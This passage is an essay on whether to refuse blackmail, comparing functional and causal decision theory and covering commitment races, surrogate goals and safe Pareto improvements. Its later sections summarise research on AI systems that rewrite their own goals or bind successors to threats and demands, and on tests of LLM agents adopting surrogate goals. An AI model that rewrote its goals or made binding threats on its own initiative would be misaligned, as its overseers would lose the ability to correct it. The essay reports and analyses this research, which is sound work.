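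Defenders of FDT may think the commitment reading gives up too much. Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of FDT don't need binding commitments, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. On the commitment reading, a target who never committed himself and has now received the letter has no reason to refuse. He can still commit himself, but only against future threats.

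## Do agents who refuse do better overall?

Defenders of refusing also argue that refusers tend to end up richer, because threateners who target only people they expect to pay leave them alone. If the purpose of making decisions is to get what one wants, people who get more of what they want seem to be deciding better. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case for functional decision theory (FDT) on this argument.

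Doing well in one problem does not show that a decision theory does well overall. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers a follower of EDT who has grown rich from Newcomb's problem and asks a causal theorist, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene concludes that this wealth does not show EDT is right, because its followers' success does not generalise to other problems. Their success does not extend to threats, for example, since they take one box in Newcomb's problem but pay the mechanical blackmailer.

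### Two ways of keeping score

Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 under threat of $50,000 in harm, and is right about 90% of payers and 90% of refusers. If she considers 1,000 people of each kind, the results are:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive a threat | 900 | 100 |
| Average loss among those who receive one | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Average loss among all 1,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |

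Among the people a blackmailer threatens, those who pay do better than those who refuse, but refusers do better when the comparison includes everyone she might have threatened. Schwarz relies on the first comparison when he says that a person who has to choose between submitting and refusing fares dramatically better by following CDT. He agrees that the second also makes sense, since an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should care how often people would blackmail it. But he doubts that average success in a population is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he admits that he cannot prove this test is better.

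Looking only at people who have received threats leaves out the main benefit of refusing, which is that people known to refuse are less likely to be threatened. But someone who has already received a threat is too late to deter that threat.

The argument from success therefore gives a good reason to want to be a refuser, and causal theorists already accept this. To show that refusing is the rational act, the argument also needs the premise that an act is rational if people disposed to perform it do better on average, which causal theorists reject. MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle whether they are judging acts, agents or decision procedures. He illustrates the difference with chess, where checkmate decides who has won, but players do well by following rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. A player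 can win more games by following such a rule than by following other rules, and still make the wrong move in some games because of it.

James, the reader who objected to Schwarz's $1 example, suggested testing decision theories the way programmers test software. Each decision problem would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and the best theory would be the one that always gets the top score. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. In the blackmail case, refusing gets the top score if the program starts before the blackmailer makes her prediction, but paying does if it starts after the letter arrives.

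### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, and followers of all other theories would be poorer. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, an online attack on FDT, describes a hypothetical government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT. A law against believing in CDT would be just as bad for causal theorists, so examples like these do not help to choose between the theories.

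Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival theory. Mechanical Blackmail is fair by this standard, because the outcome depends only on how the target responds to the letter.

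For this to work, "behaviour" has to include what the target would do if a letter came, since refusers normally don't get one. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed did mention "counterfactual behavior". Schwarz objects that followers of each theory can still interpret "depends" to suit themselves. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. They could also call the mechanical blackmailer unfair, because she takes money only from people who would choose the act with the best effects.

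Yudkowsky and Soares admit a further difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT follower always receives it, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is intuitively unfair to her, and that we should compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they do not know how to construct the matching problem in general.

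Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build, for any decision theory, a problem in which the theory's followers get less than agents who do the opposite. The agent must take one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this. If the theory recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. Nobody has to predict the agent's choice, and everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents.

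A defender of the losing theory could say that its followers don't face the same problem as other people. Someone who knows which theory he follows can work out what he will choose, so his beliefs differ from those of someone who follows another theory. Skalse finds this reply plausible but points out that it would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers and two-boxers who know their own theories expect different things in the opaque box. It would likewise rule out comparing people who refuse threats with people who pay, because they have different expectations about whether a letter will come. A defender of FDT who relied on this reply would therefore lose the comparison that the argument from success depends on.

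In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call it unrealistic to want a theory whose followers get the highest expected payoff in every situation. For any theory, there is a problem that rewards people simply for using a different theory. To judge a theory by how well its followers do, we need some idea of which problems people are likely to face.

### Newcomb's Revenge

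The demon described earlier, who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, comes from a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge. If all the predictions are correct and everyone sensibly takes both boxes from her, the payoffs are:

| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
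| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A one-boxer who faced each problem once would end up with $1,001,000, and a two-boxer would end up with $1,002,000. Being a one-boxer is therefore more profitable only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more common than the Revenge.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call the Revenge unfair, since the payoff depends on what the agent would do in another problem. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than Newcomb's original problem, because in both a demon gives $1,000,000 to people whose disposition she favours. But in Newcomb's problem, people can get the $1,000,000 by how they act in that problem. This difference may matter for deciding which theory deserves credit, but it doesn't matter to someone who wants to know which disposition will make him richer, because money lost in an unfair problem is worth as much as any other.

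*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defence of FDT, argues that the unfairness comes from deception. If the demon works by simulating the agent, FDT does badly only when the simulation believes it is facing the original problem. A simulation that knew its choice would be used for the Revenge would take both boxes, and the real agent would collect $1,001,000. The post adds that if we allow deception, we must also allow the mirror-image case, Newcomb's Apology, where the demon rewards one-boxers and then lets them take both boxes. One-boxers get $1,001,000 there and two-boxers get $1,000, so the two cases cancel out.

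This reply has two weaknesses. First, as a reader of the post objected, a simulation that knows what its choice is for no longer reveals how the person would act in the original problem, which is what the demon wanted to find out. Second, the two cases cancel only if they are equally common, which doesn't follow even if they are equally easy to describe.

In April 2023, a reader of Schwarz's post made a better reply: people often decide whether to trust someone by judging his character, so everyday life has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish the trustworthy are rare. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems may look common only because we assume people care about simple things like money, when they also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. He may be right about why people act as they do, but a threatener who wants money has an obvious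 motive to look for people who pay and avoid those who refuse. That is a reason to expect threats aimed at people known to give in to be more common than threats aimed at people known to refuse.

### A threatener who looks for refusers

The obvious way to reverse a blackmail case does no harm to followers of FDT. Suppose a woman wants to publish people's secrets but will do it only if they defy her, so she sends her letter only to those she predicts will refuse to pay. FDT recommends paying her, because she leaves alone anyone whose decision procedure outputs "pay". CDT also recommends paying, so if her predictions are correct, she never writes to followers of either theory.

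To single out followers of functional decision theory (FDT), a blackmailer has to select people by how they would respond to someone else. Suppose she finds out who would refuse an ordinary conditional blackmailer and threatens only those people with $50,000 in harm unless they pay her $10,000. Her letter makes clear who she is. FDT recommends that a person who receives it pay, because his response to her letter had no influence on whether she sent it. He loses $10,000, while someone who would have paid an ordinary blackmailer loses nothing to her.

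This case is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the target's loss depends on how he would behave in a different problem. But if he knows in advance that some people target refusers, FDT counts the money he would lose to them as a cost of refusing, because his decision about ordinary blackmailers determines whether these people come after him. If everyone demands $10,000 and nobody makes mistakes, refusing ordinary blackmailers is worthwhile only if he would get more demands from them as a payer than he would get as a refuser from people who target refusers.

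She could also copy the ordinary blackmailers' letter exactly. The target would then have to answer every letter the same way, and each of hers would cost him $50,000 if he refused. Refusing would be better only if she threatened refusers less than a fifth as often as the others threaten payers. This version is fair, since only his response to that letter matters, and FDT recommends paying if letters like hers are common enough.

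People who threaten someone because he is known to refuse need an unusual motive, since carrying out a threat normally hurts the threatener. For example, an extortionist who wants to frighten a whole street might pick the shopkeeper best known for refusing, even though that reputation deters other criminals.

### Procreation

In Schwarz's other counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than never have existed.

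Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life 2 and not existing 0, and that he is 90% sure about his father. If he follows FDT, he reasons that he gets 2 if it recommends having children. If it recommends against, he has only a 10% chance of existing to enjoy a life worth 10, for an expected value of 1. He therefore has children and is miserable. If he follows CDT, he treats his existence as settled, has no children and gets 10.

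Some readers of Schwarz's post replied that the story is inconsistent. If the father had children only to secure his own existence, the grandfather must have had the same reason, and so on back to some ancestor who had no such reason and would have stayed childless. James argued similarly that the father's existence, unlike the son's, did not depend on his own choice, so he would not have had children. Schwarz answered that the son needs only a reason to believe his father faced the same choice. This seems enough to make the case possible, because each son in the line could have good evidence about his father even if the first son was mistaken.

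Another reader argued in January 2022 that the comparison is unequal because followers of CDT have better options. For them, staying childless leads to a good life, while for followers of FDT it leads to no life at all. A defender of FDT should be wary of this reply, because causal theorists also attribute the one-boxers' wealth in Newcomb's problem to better options.

We could make the comparison more equal by supposing that everyone's father followed the same theory as his son. Most potential followers of CDT would then never be born, because their fathers would have stayed childless. The two ways of keeping score now give different results, as they do for blackmail. Among people who exist, followers of CDT are happier, and followers of FDT do better only if we count people who were never born as having done badly. With blackmail we don't have to count people who were never born, because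 a refuser who never receives a threat is alive and still has his money. This makes the argument from success more convincing for threats than for Procreation.

In Schwarz's own version, the father followed FDT whatever theory the son follows, so a son who follows CDT benefits from his father's reasoning without having to share it. Likewise, Fred can keep all of Alice's $20 if he follows CDT. In blackmail, a payer whom everyone takes for a refuser is in the same position.

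### A simulated contest

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to test the argument from success by simulation. Agents in a large population played a game many times. In each generation, 1% of them reproduced, with high scorers more likely to do so, and 1% died, with low scorers at greater risk. Another 0.1% changed type at random. Topper used three games:

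| Game | Starting population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10,000, split equally between defectors, cooperators and followers of FDT | FDT dominated |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | 3,000, split equally between CDT and FDT | FDT dominated |
| Guessing two thirds of the average guess | 10,000, split equally between random guessers, CDT and FDT | About 78% FDT and 22% CDT |

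In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here, they got 7 points each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 1. Defectors stood for followers of CDT, who always defect in a single round. Each player first received a signal about the other's type, which was right 90% of the time. Followers of FDT cooperated only with players who seemed to follow FDT too, and in the first generation they could expect 6.8 points a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, followers of FDT always defected and so lost their advantage. When followers of CDT began with a large majority, FDT still won in the end, but only with the help of the random changes of type. Without those changes, CDT's majority stayed at about nine to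 one.

The second game is the closest to blackmail, because the agents see what the predictor has done before they choose. The large prize was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents could expect 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random for six more runs. FDT quickly dominated in three of them, all with a predictor that was right at least 68.9% of the time.

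In the guessing game, followers of FDT guessed 21.05 in the first round, exactly the expected target, while followers of CDT guessed 23.68. But Topper had programmed the followers of CDT to ignore one another when estimating the average, and admits that this makes their behaviour rather shallow.

The simulation's design also determines much of the result in the other games. Agents multiply according to their average score over everything that happens to them, a scoring method that favours FDT. A causal theorist already expects one-boxers to end up richer when a good predictor rewards them. The Prisoner's Dilemma includes no agents that give off the same signals as followers of FDT but always defect. Such an agent would at first average 9.4 points against followers of FDT, who average 6.7 against each other. The simulation also has no predictor like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, which rewards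 two-boxers.

None of the three games involves threats. In a game with threats, a $10,000 demand and $50,000 of harm, refusers would multiply if the blackmailer's accuracy were above the 83.3% found earlier, and payers would multiply if it were lower. A simulation would only repeat this arithmetic. It also could not show that FDT is the right reason to refuse, because vengeful followers of CDT would refuse too and do just as well.

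### Losing money voluntarily

Causal theorists often say that followers of CDT make the best of whatever situation they are in. Oesterheld and Conitzer challenge this with a case in which a buyer who follows CDT could walk away without losing anything but buys anyway. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

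Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. But because he follows CDT, he treats the contents as fixed. He knows that at least one box is full, because the seller cannot have predicted that he would buy both. So he must give at least one of them a 50% chance or better of holding $3. That box seems worth at least 50 cents more than it costs, so he buys it.

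In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel the offer. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying. He then loses 20 cents for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

A causal theorist might reply that a rational buyer would choose at random, so nobody could predict his choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, provided she adjusts the amount in the boxes. In another variant, she takes the money out if she sees him choosing at random. A buyer who applied CDT to policies wouldn't pay on Monday, but he would still buy a box if the choice between the boxes were the only one he faced.

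This is a serious problem for CDT, but it does not show that a target should refuse to pay a blackmailer. The buyer can keep all his money by declining to buy, whereas a target who has received the Mechanical Blackmail letter will lose at least $1,000 whatever he does. It also does not show that CDT is wrong to recommend binding oneself before a threat and paying after it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a causal theorist can justify a similar change of advice in Newcomb's problem, because the agent can influence the prediction at first but not later. The buyer cannot influence the prediction on either Monday or Tuesday, because the seller made it on Sunday.

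EDT avoids this loss because it recommends buying neither box, but it still recommends paying the blackmailer once the letter has arrived.

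## What if threateners choose their dispositions too?

Refusing protects a target only from people who would rather leave refusers alone. If targets can become refusers in order to deter threats, threateners can also become people who threaten refusers anyway.

Suppose that each side can choose a disposition. The target either pays or refuses. The threatener threatens either payers only or everyone, and she always carries out her threats. She demands $10,000, the harm would cost the target $50,000, and inflicting it would cost her $20,000. Her result comes first in each cell:

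| | Target pays | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens only payers | +$10,000, −$10,000 | $0, $0 |
| Threatener threatens everyone | +$10,000, −$10,000 | −$20,000, −$50,000 |

If the target becomes a refuser first and the threatener can see it, she does best to threaten only payers, and he loses nothing. If she starts threatening everyone first and he can see that, he does best to pay, and she gains $10,000. So each wants to settle on a disposition first and make it visible. If neither sees what the other has done, they may end up in the bottom right-hand cell, the worst result for both.

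### Changing in response to refusers

A threatener who meets only refusers earns nothing, so she may gain by becoming someone who threatens everyone. When the harm is greater than the demand, the main theories all recommend paying someone who would have made the threat anyway. Targets who follow FDT would refuse her as she is, but might pay her after the change. With the figures above, the change is worthwhile if more than two thirds of her targets would then pay. If carrying out a threat cost her only $1,000, one in ten would be enough.

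The target can ignore a threatener's change of disposition. He pays people who threaten everyone for reasons such as spite, but refuses anyone who started threatening everyone in order to get paid. If the threatener can foresee this, she has no reason to change. A reader in an online debate about blackmail proposed such a policy, giving in only to irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made irrational.

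But she can go a step further and become someone who makes the change regardless of what she expects targets to think of it. If he pays her because no policy of his could have prevented the change, she gains. He can extend his policy to cover this second move, and she can make a third. The payoff table looks the same at every step, and nothing in it determines where they should stop.

The target's policy also requires him to know why she threatens everyone. If an employer trained her to do it because it was profitable, he should refuse her too. It is less clear what he should do if nobody decided that she should threaten everyone. Blackmailers might copy whoever earns the most, so that the habit spreads because people pay. His own refusal would then have had almost no effect on whether she acquired it.

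Parfit's story of the bomber and his captive depends on the bomber missing his chance to move first. Parfit remarks that the bomber has "foolishly" not threatened to disregard his captive's change into a threat-ignorer. If the bomber had made this threat in time, the captive would have expected to die soon after changing, and would have done better to remain a slave.

Parfit also imagines a world where nobody can deceive anyone else and, at first, nobody does what he believes will be worse for himself. The first person to become a threat-fulfiller in this world would do very well. He might use threats only for defence, but he could also demand the largest share of the benefits from any joint project, or enslave people. Parfit's answer is for the others to become threat-ignorers. He concludes that each person would probably do best as a threat-ignorer who also keeps promises.

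This reassuring result depends on Parfit's definition of a threat-fulfiller as someone who will carry out a threat at a loss, but will make one only if he expects to gain by it. Such a person leaves threat-ignorers alone. Someone disposed to make threats even at a loss would threaten them anyway, and both sides would suffer.

### The baron and the countess

Participants in the same online debate explored what happens when each side tries to reason about the other's plans. Their example followed a model that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units if it were exposed. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. He has four possible plans: never tell, always tell, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she doesn't. He works out how she would respond to each and finds that she would pay only under the last, so he adopts it and gains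 10.

The model assumes that the countess takes the baron's plan as given and looks for her best response, while he compares plans by predicting how she would respond to each. If both reasoned as he does, each would assume that the other adapts, and they could not both be right.

One reader objected that the countess could decide never to pay, whatever the baron did. If he took that as fixed, his best plan would be to keep quiet, and she would lose nothing. A defender of the model replied that it shows only that a countess who reasons in one particular way is open to blackmail, and that she could reason differently. This seems right, but it means we can't use the model to predict who will win. If she sticks to refusing and he sticks to his threat, he exposes the affair and each loses 100.

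Another reader complained that the model assumes threats are believed, when getting anyone to believe them is the hardest part of making them. If the countess is sure to pay, the baron never has to do what he threatens, so he might as well threaten to burn down his own palace too. In practice she would doubt a threat that would hurt him so badly to carry out.

### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general danger. It considers agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their options and do not care how those options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever commitments they know others have made. When two of them meet, each gains by committing first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head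 towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

According to *The Commitment Races problem*, who commits *first* depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not only on clock time. A driver who throws out the steering wheel a second early gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it and throws out theirs too. Schelling had described a similar danger for a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter. Each can bind himself by signing, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may already have signed incompatible terms.

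This can happen even when both sides bet sensibly. In the table above, suppose that anyone who has not yet committed will see the other's commitment and adapt to it. Then committing to threaten everyone is a good bet for the threatener if she thinks the chance that the target has already committed to refusing is below one in three. Committing to refuse is a good bet for the target if he thinks the chance that she has already committed to threatening everyone is below one in five. If each puts the chance at 10%, both commit, and together they lose $70,000.

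The danger remains even when both sides have good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. To one, bullying is any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

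These standards can easily conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, they get nothing unless they agree, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Ben $33.33, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could use. If Ann has committed to accepting no less than $66.67 and Ben to accepting no less than $50, they get nothing, even though each is asking only for a fair share under a respectable theory of fairness.

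Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents might foresee this and still not wait. They benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each one benefits from committing early, while it still knows little. People seldom get into such fights, but Kokotajlo thinks software might be able to bind itself, and prove that it had done so, more easily than people can. He gives the example of a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't truly commit to it. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem.

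In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe how an AI might bind itself by rewriting its own goals. It could make giving in to blackmail terrible by its new standards, or make itself want to carry out its threats. Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually do this only if it expected the change to serve its old goals, cared how others treated it, and had goals that others could at least partly observe. Both a target and a threatener could meet these conditions, so the ability to rewrite goals doesn't favour either of them.

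### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A refuser also needs to know which demands to refuse. Parfit's threat-fulfiller who insists on the largest share of a joint project is making a threat by Parfit's definition, since both sides lose if the project fails. But someone who rejected every offer that came with a threat to walk away could hardly buy a house. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it and get nothing otherwise. One insists on $80. Should a refuser turn down the remaining $20?

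One test for a threat is whether the demand leaves the recipient worse off than some default, usually what would have happened if the other person had done nothing. Someone who accepts $20 out of $100 is better off than if the two had never met, so the offer is a trade and he should accept it. But it is hard to choose the default. Readers of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* discussed a man who will save a drowning child only for $1,000. He is selling a service if the default is that he walks past, but practising extortion if the default is what he ought to do. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. If people normally split such sums equally, the default may be $50 each, and the bargainer who offers $20 is threatening to take $30 away.

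Another test is whether the other person makes the demand only because they expect it to work. One reader suggested asking what they would do if they thought the target could not respond to incentives at all. Stormy would leave Donald alone, so Donald should refuse her. The journalist would sell his secret to the newspaper, so her offer is a trade. A bargainer who knew that nobody would accept $20 would probably offer more, so by this test the target should refuse the $20.

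But this test also covers much ordinary business. A baker charges $3 for a loaf because she expects customers to pay it, and might charge $2 if she knew they would refuse. To avoid treating her as a blackmailer, a customer has to ask whether he would like what she would do if she expected him to refuse. Another reader pointed out that a target is glad if a blackmailer goes and finds someone else, but a customer is sorry if a trader does. Refusing $20 is sensible if the bargainer would then offer $50, and foolish if he would take his project to another partner.

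The test also gives threateners a reason to become cruel. A threatener who came to enjoy hurting people would harm her target even if he could not respond to incentives, so her demand for payment would count as an offer to stop. The reader who proposed the test noticed this and replied that the threatener would not have become cruel unless she had expected the target to respond, which leads to the same regress as before.

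Under the remaining test, Parfit's, a demand is a threat if the person making it would lose by following through. The bargainer gives up $80 if he walks away, so he is making a threat. If someone else has offered him $80, he loses nothing by leaving, so he is only giving a warning. This test helps the target judge whether refusing could work, because a person with nothing to lose has little reason to change his mind. But a target who holds out for $50 is also making a threat by this test, since both of them lose if the deal collapses. Two people who each rejected all such threats might never agree on anything.

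| Test | Stormy's demand | The journalist's offer | $80 of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he be worse off than if the other person did nothing? | Yes: refuse | Yes: refuse | No: accept |
| Does the other person make the demand only because it is expected to work? | Yes: refuse | No: consider paying | Probably: refuse |
| Would the other person lose by following through? | Yes: refuse | No: consider paying | Yes, unless there is another partner |

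The tests give the same result for Stormy but not for the other two. For hard bargains, the most useful question is what the other person would have done if he had expected a refusal, and whether that would have been better for the target. The answer depends on the particular person and circumstances, so two sensible people may disagree, and a policy based on their answers can still lead to a clash.

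### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky has suggested a response to hard bargains that does not require a sharp line. The target decides what share he considers fair and sometimes accepts less, but rarely enough that the other person gains nothing by demanding more. If the target considers $50 fair, he accepts the $80 demand with a probability just below 62.5%. The bargainer then gets slightly less than $50 on average, so he would do better to ask for $50. If he asks for $55, the target accepts with a probability just below 91%.

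This makes small disagreements about fairness cost much less, because the deal usually goes ahead, but large ones are still expensive. Against someone who insists on $80, the target gets only about $12.50 on average. He could have had $20 for certain, so he is not one of Kokotajlo's consequentialists, who would take it. The method also fails to deter a bargainer who committed to demanding $80 before learning how the target would respond.

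The same idea can make refusing blackmail much cheaper. At the stakes of the Mechanical Blackmail, a threatener who cares about average gains needs to be about 99.9% sure of payment. A target could therefore deter her by randomly refusing slightly more than one demand in a thousand. If she threatened him by mistake, he would lose about $2,000 on average, compared with $1,000,000 if he always refused. But this works only if she can predict his chance of refusing and not how the random choice will turn out. A perfect predictor would threaten him whenever he was going to pay. And about once in every thousand threats, the random choice would require him to accept ruin when he could still pay $1,000 instead.

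### Making commitments conditional

Each side might try to avoid a clash by making its commitment depend on the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of an AI that will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. This protects both, because neither can gain by pretending to have made the commitment.

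Conditional commitments work less well when two sides disagree about how to divide something. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead commit its successor to drop the demand if it learns that the other side has made an incompatible one. But an AI known to back down gives others a reason to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

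*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI could escape the influence of others by making its own commitment before simulating them. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the scheme might work in a more limited way, by keeping a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

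### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that some threats will fail and try to make those failures harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example of a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told the agent to treat her burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, she loses $100, as she would have with the advertisements, but Bob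 loses nothing.

A surrogate goal would change the bottom-right cell of the table at the start of this section from losses of $20,000 and $50,000 to losses of $20,000 and nothing. Because it would not make the target any less likely to pay, the threatener has no reason to object to it, whereas she would object to a commitment never to pay.

Alice must believe that the agent really cares about the burnt money. Bob doesn't care about it, so he would be tempted to tell the agent to refuse, and if Alice suspected this she would go back to the advertisements. She also needs a reason to switch. DiGiovanni suggests having the agent treat a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend slightly more than $100 on harming Bob, so she can get the same result at slightly less risk. It is hard to see how Donald could meet these conditions in person, since he can't make himself dread Stormy burning her own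 money.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked best, and a method using three separate prompts came close. In this method, the model first judges whether the threat is to burn money, then rewrites such a threat as an ordinary one, and finally makes a decision from a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

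Keeping the steps separate matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be more likely to refuse, as Bob would be. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, changing the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5% in unrelated situations that involved burning money, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiments tested only the target's behaviour, so they do not show whether a threatener would believe the goal is real and threaten it instead.

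### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how people bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off no matter how they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the general idea in 2022. It is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study versions that rely on promises that the other side can see being broken. The players might promise not to use certain options, which is a form of disarmament. Or they might promise to let a "token game", in which they only announce moves, determine what they really do.

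Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. The second player has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. She would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better for her. But the 8 is more than the two of them could get in any other way, and they can agree to share it:

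| Announced moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the token game, if the first player announces "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives her 3 of his 8. If both announce "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Every payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons for choosing one move over another as in the original game. In either game, a player who wants the highest average payoff should dare only if the other is more than five sixths likely to swerve. Neither player does worse in the token game, and both can see this even if each expected to win the original.

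The token game makes a clash less harmful but no less likely. Each player still wants to be the first to commit to daring, and the worst outcome is still the one where both commit. The players must also be able to make binding promises together before the game starts, and must expect people to play the two games in the same way.

The 2026 paper allows the players to destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the announcements. If an outsider is willing to buy the contract, such improvements exist in almost every game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In randomly generated games, payments between the players produced substantially larger and more frequent improvements than earlier methods did.

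DiGiovanni describes a version that fits the dispute over $80 of $100. One AI will demand half of a prize whatever happens, and another will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause saying that if they fail to agree, and the other has a similar clause, they will fight less destructively, without the device.

Less harmful conflicts could encourage bolder demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that a party might insist on before joining. The first is that the other side demands the same as it would have if this party had not joined. The second, stricter condition is that the other side demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that this party would not join. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival joins, which meets the first condition. It would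 still fail the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the rival would stay out. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. The parties might also prefer different improvements, and would then have to bargain over those.

An agent that chooses its demands first and adopts a surrogate goal afterwards can make those demands knowing that a failed threat won't harm it, which gives the other side reason to distrust it. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other commitment about how to bargain. A target who has already received a threat is too late to adopt one.
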